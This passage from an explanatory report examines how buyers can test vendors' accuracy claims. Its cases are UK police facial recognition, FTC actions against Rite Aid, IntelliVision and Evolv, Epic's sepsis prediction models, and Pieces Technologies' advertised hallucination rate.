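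Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and raised the threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. According to police documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. So either most of the candidates the police lost were wrong, or real photos of suspects score much lower than the volunteers' photos did, or both.

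The Home Office and police chiefs wouldn't disclose the threshold in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. NPL's results suggest that this setting is about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large. The summary says only that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

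### From 180,000 photos to 19 million

The national database holds about 19 million custody photos, roughly 100 times as many as NPL searched, and each added face is another possible false match. Computer Weekly reports that in an earlier NPL test, software from the Japanese company NEC falsely matched one person in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000, but one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 at the same threshold. A threshold that avoids false matches in a small database may therefore produce many in a large one.

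The mix of people in the database also affects the false positive rate. NPL used equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups, including about 30,000 photos each of Black women and white men. In the arrest figures it cites, about 1% of people in these groups are Black women and 69% are white men. If the national database has similar proportions, it has about six times as many photos of Black women as the test did, and more than 400 times as many of white men. Wrong matches usually have the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search photo, so the false positive rate would probably rise more for white men. The ratio between the two groups' rates in the laboratory therefore can't be used to predict the ratio in police work.

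NPL estimated how the demographics of the people police search for might affect the results. With a threshold of 0.70 and searches in proportion to arrests, Black women made up 9% of the wrong top matches, about nine times their share of arrests. But this calculation used the balanced database.

Picture quality is another difference. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well framed, whereas police often search with stills from security cameras, and the database photos can be poor too. Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectors found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images taken there between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

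### The Home Office's response

The Home Office received a draft of NPL's report in March 2024, as the policing minister acknowledged in Jones (2026), in *Police*, but did not publish the report until December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

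The Home Office announced that it had bought a replacement from the French company Idemia, which it chose partly on the bidders' performance in its own tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the software made no errors on the same photos. Outside that range, differences between demographic groups reappeared. At one stricter setting, the software missed the right person in about 10% of searches for Black women and 5% of those for Black men.

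This is strong evidence that the new software is better, but weaker evidence that it has no bias. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. By the 3/*n* rule, a test with no false matches among 60 people can't rule out that up to 5% of such people would trigger one. Taking many photos of each person doesn't solve this, because some people have unusually many lookalikes and extra photos don add more people to the sample. Confirming that the threshold still works would also require a test on a database the size of the national one.

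In the meantime, the Home Office relied on people to catch the mistakes. It said that a trained operator and an investigating officer must examine every match, a safeguard NPL had not tested. It also asked the police inspectorate to check how the system was working, and the inspectors' findings came out in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says some investigators didn't know that a match is a lead, not evidence, and that officers had relied too heavily on the software in a small number of cases.

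The same month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out plans for a law on police use of biometrics and an independent body that could enforce standards.

### One police force, several tests

Essex Police uses live facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight. Cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, which usually has about 2,000 names. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises these deployments, shows what a buyer can learn from different kinds of test.

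When choosing the product, the force relied on NIST results that the supplier had given it. In those results, the chance of a false match between two photos was 5 in 10,000 for white women and 11 in 10,000 for Black women. The second rate is more than double the first, though the supplier emphasised that the difference was only 6 in 10,000. The figures are also for verification, at a threshold far too loose for scanning a crowd. If every comparison had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false match, a passer-by compared with 2,000 people would trigger a false alert about 86% of the time.

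The force then ran its own two-day test with police officers and saw no false positives at a threshold of 45 on the software's 100-point scale, but it set the threshold at 55 for live use. NPL later found statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 50 and below, which the two-day test had missed.

NPL and researchers from the University of Cambridge both tested the software for the force. NPL used footage from 2022 deployments in London and South Wales. At a threshold of 55, with 18,000 people on the watchlist, the software identified 89% of the listed people who walked past. The rate varied from 84% at Oxford Circus to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. Cambridge sent 188 actors past the cameras in 2025 and found that the software identified just over half of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no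 false matches*.

A smaller check by the force fits the lower figure better. During a deployment in Southend, the live system raised five alerts, one of them false. The force then replayed the footage with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. The software repeated those five alerts and flagged four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist, though staff couldn't be certain. If they were, the live system found four people on the watchlist and missed four. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but any buyer with stored footage could run the same check and gather more cases.

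Both studies found that the software was best at identifying Black men, though the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge study, not in NPL's. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of a disproportionate effect in false alerts. But Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the Cambridge researchers as reporting that four of six false alerts involved Black people, who made up 24% of observations. If the alerts were independent, a share at least this high would occur by chance about 3% of the time. They may not have been independent, since one actor with a close lookalike on the watchlist could have caused several. The researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

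The force's own records look much better than either test. It counted four false alerts among 2.6 million faces. NPL measured one false alert per 5,700 faces with a watchlist of 18,000, which would be roughly one per 50,000 with a watchlist of 2,000. At that rate, 2.6 million faces would produce about 50 false alerts. The difference might come from how the force counts. It recorded its first false alert when officers approached the wrong person, so it may have left out alerts that operators dismissed on screen. The camera may also have counted some people several times.

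All four false alerts had causes specific to how the force used the tool. The first occurred because someone had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original image. Another involved a side-on photo of a missing child, which scored 75 against the wrong person, so even a much higher threshold would not have prevented it. After three false alerts in nine days in August 2025, the force paused deployments and had the software reject smaller faces.

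Deployments resumed in April 2026, and Corsight has since announced 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces. By the 3/*n* rule, the true false-match rate could be as high as one in 118,000. The announcement includes no estimate of how many wanted people the cameras missed.

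## Rite Aid, IntelliVision and Evolv: claims examined by the US Federal Trade Commission

According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid scanned its customers' faces for years without ever measuring how often the software picked out the wrong person. Essex Police, by contrast, tested its cameras before relying on them. Rite Aid was a buyer, but in 2024 the FTC brought similar cases against two vendors. IntelliVision had advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias", and Evolv had sold schools a scanner that it said would detect all weapons.

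The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can compel companies to hand over contracts, emails and logs. It files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. IntelliVision and Evolv neither admitted nor denied them, and Rite Aid disputed the facial recognition allegations. The complaints give only the FTC's account, although the resulting orders bind the companies.

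### Rite Aid: a buyer that didn't ask

In its complaint, the FTC (2023) describes cameras that compared customers with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest". When the software's confidence score passed a threshold, staff received an alert on their phones, usually without the score. Staff had instructions to approach most people on the list, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

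Rite Aid used two vendors. It allegedly did not ask the first for any information about testing, and signed a contract in which the vendor made "no representations or warranties" about the accuracy of its facial recognition and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Some alerts also included a notice that the user bore "the entire risk as to the quality and performance" of the information. The second vendor's alerts included the words "PROBABLE match" and advice to use discretion.

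Such disclaimers give the buyer notice that it must get evidence of accuracy elsewhere, though they don't show that the software was bad, since vendors of ordinary software use them too. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few shops without calculating how often the alerts were wrong, then expanded. When it changed vendors, it again obtained no test results. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

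The FTC found much of its evidence in Rite Aid's alert logs. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 5,000 alerts came from shops over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist. One photo set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days. Another, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Alerts from this photo made up nearly 5% of all alerts in the period, so the system must have produced more than 20,000 in about two months.

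Rite Aid could have noticed these patterns without knowing any customer's identity. It couldn't have calculated its false positive rate, because staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, but they did record thousands of false matches.

Good test results from the vendors might not have helped much, because Rite Aid often gave the software poor photos. The company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they added blurry or badly lit pictures that broke its own rules.

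Staff didn't reliably catch the mistakes either. They were supposed to call out the person's name before asking them to leave, but by July 2020 most watchlist entries had no name. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case they called the police about a Black woman, although employees described the watchlist photo as "a white lady with blonde hair".

The FTC's evidence on race is less direct than its press release implies. The release states that Rite Aid's technology was more likely to generate false positives in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. In the complaint, the agency alleges that alerts in those areas were more likely to have low confidence scores, and that low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. Together these make a higher rate of false alerts likely, but nobody could measure the rate because so many outcomes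 were missing. There is stronger evidence about who was exposed to the technology. About 80% of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where White people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the shops with facial recognition were in such areas.

Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023) reports that Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations. The company said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier. "Pilot" seems to understate a programme that ran from at least 2012 to 2020 in hundreds of stores, by the FTC's count.

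The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years, according to FTC guidance on the case. The company had to delete the photos it had collected and any models derived from them. If it later used another automated biometric system for security, it would need proof of accuracy beforehand and regular testing afterwards. It would also have to notify people in writing when it added them to the system, and shut the system down if it had reason to believe that errors were contributing to a risk of harm. Rite Aid paid no fine, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). It closed its last shops in October 2025, so it will probably never carry out the required testing. The case shows that the FTC may treat a buyer's failure to test a tool as an unfair practice, even if the vendor never promised that the tool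 was accurate.

### IntelliVision: "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision claimed that its software was among the most accurate on the market, had no gender or racial bias, had been trained on millions of faces, and could not be fooled by a photo or video. A buyer could have checked the first two claims for free. According to the FTC complaint, the company had submitted algorithms to NIST's public tests in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) adds that the software was not among the hundred best algorithms NIST had tested.

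Buyers had no way, however, to inspect the training data behind IntelliVision's claim about it. The FTC alleged that the software had learned from images of only about 100,000 people. The agency also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its photo and video claim, which doesn't show that anyone had fooled the software. A vendor can break the law by making a claim it can't support, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

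Ferguson, one of the FTC's two Republican commissioners at the time, supported the case but didn't want it to define "bias". He noted that people might judge bias by a developer's intentions or diligence instead of by error rates. But because IntelliVision hadn't said which meaning it intended, he thought it needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might take from the claim. One such meaning was that false positive and false negative rates were equal across groups, which wasn't true of IntelliVision's software. This reasoning would have been useful in the COMPAS dispute, where the vendor and its critics each chose the measure that suited them. A vendor that advertises a "fair" tool without defining the word has to show that the tool is fair in several senses, some of which may conflict.

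The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in January 2025, forbids IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate. The order lasts at least 20 years. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups, and it doesn't require the company to show the tests to customers.

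### Evolv: a scanner for "all weapons"

Evolv leases walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It promoted them as a way to find weapons without making people empty their pockets or bags. Its chief executive said the company had electronic signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". According to the FTC's announcement of the case, Evolv also claimed its scanners were more accurate than metal detectors and could cut labour costs by 70%.

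In October 2022 an Evolv scanner at a school in Utica, New York, reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. Officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC also alleged that scanners elsewhere had missed weapons but flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting for knives, but acknowledged that it would still miss some and cause more false alarms, and that it might require extra staff.

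As with facial recognition thresholds, a vendor can quote the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false alarm rate from a less sensitive one. A buyer needs both figures for the same setting, preferably for its own visitors. When New York City tried the scanners in the subway in 2024, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, according to the digital rights group EFF. The false alarm rate was about 4% of scans, far below the figure from Utica. But if each knife caused one alarm, 91% of the alarms were false. The figures also don't show how many weapons the scanners missed, since that would require searching people who hadn't set off an alarm.

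Extra staff can cost more than the machines. Utah's Granite School District paid $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff to run the scanners, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Over four years, staff account for about 78% of the total. The district called the scanners an "effective deterrent" and said fewer people were bringing weapons to school. That may be true, but the number of weapons found would also fall if the scanners missed more of them.

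### A "fully independent" test

The FTC's other allegation against Evolv concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. NCS4 observed the scanners at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. Its public report gave Evolv an overall score of 2.84 out of 3, which the company advertised as validation from a "trusted, fully independent third party".

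A longer private report, which the security research firm IPVM obtained through a public records request and shared with the BBC, was less flattering. The scanner scored 1.3 out of 3 for large knives and missed them on 42% of 24 walkthroughs, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. That is ten misses, which matches the 58% detection rate in NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. IPVM gives a detection rate of 53%, which doesn't match any whole number of detections out of 24, so it may have averaged the rates for different knives. With so few walkthroughs, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, but a single miss disproves a claim to detect all weapons.

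The public report obscured the knife result by averaging it with others. According to IPVM, the report combined eight tests of weapons and other metal objects into a single score of 2.7. If the tests counted equally, the other seven must have averaged about 2.9. In the overall score, the knife test counted as much as a test of whether a tablet displayed an icon when it lost its connection.

Evolv had considerable influence over both the test and the report. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, which draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents, reports that Evolv paid for the exercise. Two sources estimated the cost at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two lunches at a listed price of $10,000 each. It drafted the scoring criteria and delivered the final version the day before the test. When the first results arrived, an Evolv executive wrote that they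 "appear lower than expected".

The report then went through at least 14 drafts. Evolv's staff used tracked changes to delete the knife score and the finding that knives "were not consistently detected". The published version also left out the evaluators' advice to be fully transparent with potential customers. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the scanner's audible alarm, but NCS4 kept it.

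Evolv told IPVM that it had never requested changes to the scores, which is hard to reconcile with that email. It defended keeping the report private, arguing that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would help attackers, and said customers could read the report if they signed a confidentiality agreement. The security concern is reasonable, but it doesn't justify advertising the scanner as able to find all weapons. NCS4 replied that Evolv had used tracked changes only to give feedback, and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It added that its reports were "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which undermines Evolv's claim that the report validated its scanner.

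According to Ferguson's (2024) statement on the Evolv case, the company was charged with failing to disclose that it had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored lunches at its conferences.

### Which schools could cancel

The order, which the court approved on December 5, 2024, gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) limits this right to schools and school districts that had signed between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023. It excludes any that had:

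- run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying;
- bought 15 or more scanners;
- added and deployed more scanners over 45 days after first using them at a school.

Stadiums and hospitals couldn't cancel under the order. The exclusions presumably reflect the idea that customers who have tried the product, or bought more of it, are less likely to have relied on the advertising. Evolv estimated that the right to cancel covered about 8% of its customers and 237 of its 5,323 scanners, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*.

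Schools that cancelled could stop future payments but got no refund, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not recover money under the part of the law it was using. Another commissioner, Holyoak (2024), supported the complaint but thought even the right to cancel went too far. Ferguson disagreed, and described a remedy buyers may have without the FTC's help. A customer who signs a contract because of a material misrepresentation can generally cancel it and seek its money back. The customer would have to show what the vendor had claimed, so keeping the brochures and sales emails would help. A contract like Rite Aid's, in which the vendor makes no representations about accuracy, would probably weaken the case.

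Evolv said it disagreed with the allegations, and that the FTC had challenged how it described the technology in past marketing, not its "core efficacy". But the FTC did allege that the scanners failed to detect weapons reliably, although the order lets Evolv keep selling them. The order also allows Evolv to advertise detection rates if the claims aren't misleading and it has evidence for them, though EFF and NBC Chicago describe the restrictions as if it couldn't.

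### Evidence before the claim

This requirement comes from the advertising policy the FTC set out in 1984, under which a company must have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. Evolv's order defines "competent and reliable evidence" much as IntelliVision's defines testing, but also accepts research and analysis. The evidence must be sufficient when considered alongside everything else that is known, so Evolv can't rely on one good test result and ignore several bad ones.

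Buyers can ask for the same evidence before they sign. IntelliVision's order lists the records the company must keep about its tests, and this list works well as a checklist for buying facial recognition software.

| Record that IntelliVision must keep | What it can tell a buyer |
|---|---|
| Date and results of each test | Whether the test came before the claim |
| Number of photos and number of different people | Whether millions of photos show far fewer people |
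| Any changes made to the photos | Whether different lighting and angles are real or simulated |
| Skin tone and demographic data, if collected | Whether the vendor could have compared groups |
| Anything that contradicts the results | Whether there was a less flattering test |

The vendor may refuse to share its evidence, since neither order entitles customers to see it. The buyer can then ask the vendor to state the claim in the contract, including the measure, setting and test population, and to remove any disclaimer that contradicts it. If the vendor refuses this too, it may not trust its own figures.

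Some claims are too broad for any test to support. No test can show that a scanner detects "all weapons". Even a long run of walkthroughs without a miss would show only that it rarely misses the kinds of weapon tested, at the setting used. A finite test can't establish "zero bias" either, so a buyer should ask how large a difference between groups the test could have missed.

### The FTC since 2025

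Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, and the agency has continued to demand evidence for vendors' claims. That year it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text. The resulting order again requires competent and reliable evidence for such claims.

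The agency has become more reluctant to hold vendors responsible for what customers might do with their tools. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of earlier FTC orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. In December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson had opposed that case from the start, while all five commissioners had voted for the complaint against Evolv. The current FTC therefore seems more likely to take an interest in a buyer misled by a specific accuracy claim than in one worried about how a tool could be misused.

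## Hospital AI: buyers who tested the tool on their own patients

The FTC usually examines a vendor's claims after customers have bought the tool. Hospitals can check some claims themselves, because their records show which patients a tool flagged and which fell ill. Researchers at the University of Michigan used such records to test a widely used sepsis alarm and found it much less accurate than its vendor had reported. Errors in AI-written summaries of patient records are harder to count, especially when the vendor claims fewer than one serious error in 100,000.

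### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. Epic Systems sells electronic record software to hospitals, and in 2018 it added a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but the model was proprietary.

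Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They needed only the model's scores and the patients' records, not its formula. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

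The AUC, the ranking measure that agencies used to test COMPAS, is in this case the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, so it doesn't depend on the threshold a hospital picks. A hospital can't work out from the AUC alone how many alerts its nurses will receive.

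At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations in which sepsis occurred (67%). It caught the other 843, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients for each true case. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, and that number is probably the best measure of what the alarm could have added to the doctors' own judgement.

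Epic's figures may still have been correct by its own definition. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score could partly reflect a diagnosis they had already made.

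Michigan's result didn't apply everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than a coin toss) to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

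### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's past patients and uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). In a video meeting in February 2025, Epic's staff told researchers that the second version's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites.

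In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For comparison, they set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
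| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per case in the next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

This time Epic's figures were fairly accurate, and the AUC at two of the systems was higher than Epic had reported. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site, where the old model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old model, while 95 organisations, running 731 hospitals, had the new one.

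MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but most of its alerts would be wrong. In 10,000 visits there, about 180 patients would have sepsis. The model would catch 108 of them and wrongly flag about 390 of the other 9,820. An alert in Oregon was more likely to be correct because sepsis was over three times as common there.

The thresholds varied too, and Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay. Their audit found no major differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group.

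### How timing changes the apparent accuracy

The AUCs in the table count each visit once. A case counts as caught if the model's score passes the threshold at any point before sepsis begins, whether an hour or three days earlier. Wong, Currey and colleagues also assessed every score separately, at 15-minute intervals, by checking whether sepsis followed within four hours. This lowered the AUC to between 0.75 and 0.86. Michigan's model caught 60% of cases at some point in the visit, but only 25% of its scores in the four hours before sepsis were high enough to trigger an alert.

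A hospital can reasonably use the figure for whole visits if it wants a watchlist of patients to monitor more closely, but it needs the four-hour figure if it wants alerts that send a nurse to the bedside at once. A vendor that quotes an AUC without saying which kind it is has left out information the buyer needs.

An alarm also adds little if it sounds after the doctor has acted, so the researchers repeated the test using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or for a culture or lactate test, which doctors use to look for sepsis. The new model's AUC fell by no more than 0.03, and it typically flagged the cases it caught 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors did. The old model had performed poorly in this kind of test.

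The first hour in hospital is a bigger gap in the study. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by then and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

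### Testing a tool locally

A local validation tests the tool on the buyer's own cases, in the buyer's own setting. For an alarm like Epic's, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Define the illness and the warning time before looking at any results.
2. Run the tool silently on every eligible patient for a few months, recording its scores without showing them to staff.
3. Compare the scores with what happened, and with the first signs that doctors had noticed the problem themselves.
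4. Choose a threshold from these results, and count the alerts that each ward would receive.
5. Repeat the test when the vendor updates the model or the hospital's patients change.

The silent period matters because live alerts can make a tool look more accurate than it is. A doctor who receives an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 criteria for suspected infection. The four health systems couldn't avoid this problem entirely, because they relied on the alarm for patient care and had to test the new version after switching it on. They found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same, which is somewhat reassuring.

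Another weakness of the definition is that it only includes patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so if the model detected a case that every doctor missed, the study would count it as a false alarm. Because the new model was trained using the same definition, a hospital that defines sepsis differently may get a different result. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

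Hospitals can also learn from cases where staff overrule a tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health AI, describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. So the reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. People could see how often the two differed only because both decisions were recorded, though the difference doesn't prove that the reviewers were right.

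### Pieces Technologies and its advertised error rate

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals gave the company patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI generates.

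In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced that its investigation had found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that the settlement described the products as "meant to be relied on by physicians". An unsupported figure could therefore affect patient care.

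Pieces paid no penalty. It agreed to disclose its accuracy figures clearly and conspicuously, according to Holland & Knight (2024), and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on its software. The company denied breaking the law or misrepresenting its error rate. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that the company also disputed the state's description of the deal. Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it had signed the agreement to advance discussions about regulating clinical AI. No court ruled on whether the advertised rate was true.

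### How many summaries someone would have to check

The 3/*n* rule shows how much evidence such a claim needs. Suppose each summary has the same chance *p* of containing a severe error, independently of the others. The chance of finding no errors in *n* summaries is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean result happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

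To show that *p* is below 1 in 100,000, a buyer has to check about 300,000 summaries (*n*) and find no severe errors. If a doctor needs five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the check takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full time. If the doctor finds one severe error, the upper bound on *p* rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim requires about 474,000 summaries.

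A hospital can disprove the claim with much less work. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a hospital that checked 1,000 summaries would have only a 1% chance of finding any severe errors, so finding even one would be strong evidence against the advertised rate. Finding none would only support a claim that the rate is below 3 in 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and they often won't be. If the software copies yesterday's mistake into today's summary, ten summaries of the same patient provide much less information than ten summaries of different patients. A software update may require a new count.

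Pieces described a much faster method to Healthcare Dive. Its system selects random summaries, and a second AI compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews and corrects the flagged ones. The physician apparently doesn't see the errors that the second AI misses, so if that AI catches only half of severe errors, a true rate of 2 per 100,000 will look like 1 per 100,000. To use the method as evidence, the vendor would also have to measure what share of known errors the second AI catches.

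### When reviewers disagree about errors

If a summary says a patient still takes a blood thinner she stopped last month, one doctor may call the error severe because it could delay an operation, while another may call it minor because the surgeon would check the medication list anyway.

Imagine that two doctors review the same 1,000 summaries. One finds 12 severe errors and the other finds 8, but they agree on only 5. A vendor could report an error rate of 0.5% by counting the errors that both doctors called severe, while a critic could report 1.5% by counting those that either did. The doctors agree on 99% of the summaries, which sounds reassuring, but most of that agreement is about summaries with nothing wrong. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

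$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.990-0.980}{1-0.980} \approx 0.5$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each doctor had flagged as many summaries as they actually did, but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so these doctors' agreement is about halfway between the two.

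Disagreement matters even more when errors are very rare. If a reviewer wrongly labels one summary in 10,000 as a severe error, a check of 300,000 summaries will produce about 30 false findings. At the rate Pieces advertised, those summaries would contain no more than about three real severe errors.

A hospital can reduce the problem by writing down what counts as severe, with examples, before the review begins. Two doctors can then review the summaries separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The hospital should ask the vendor for the same details, since "fewer than 1 per 100,000" means little unless the hospital knows what counted as an error and who looked for it.

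### The federal disclosure rule

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required vendors of certified health record software to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. It lists 31 items, including who developed and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed in validation, and how the vendor will maintain it. People often call the resulting document a model card. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

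The vendor writes the card, but it can still be useful. If a card like this had stated that Epic's first model was validated against billing codes, hospitals would have had a good reason to run their own tests.

In October 2026, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes both the disclosure and the risk-management requirements. It takes effect on December 28, with a few provisions following in January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had originally proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to a letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026) that compared model cards to nutrition labels. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, but it still eliminates the model card requirement.

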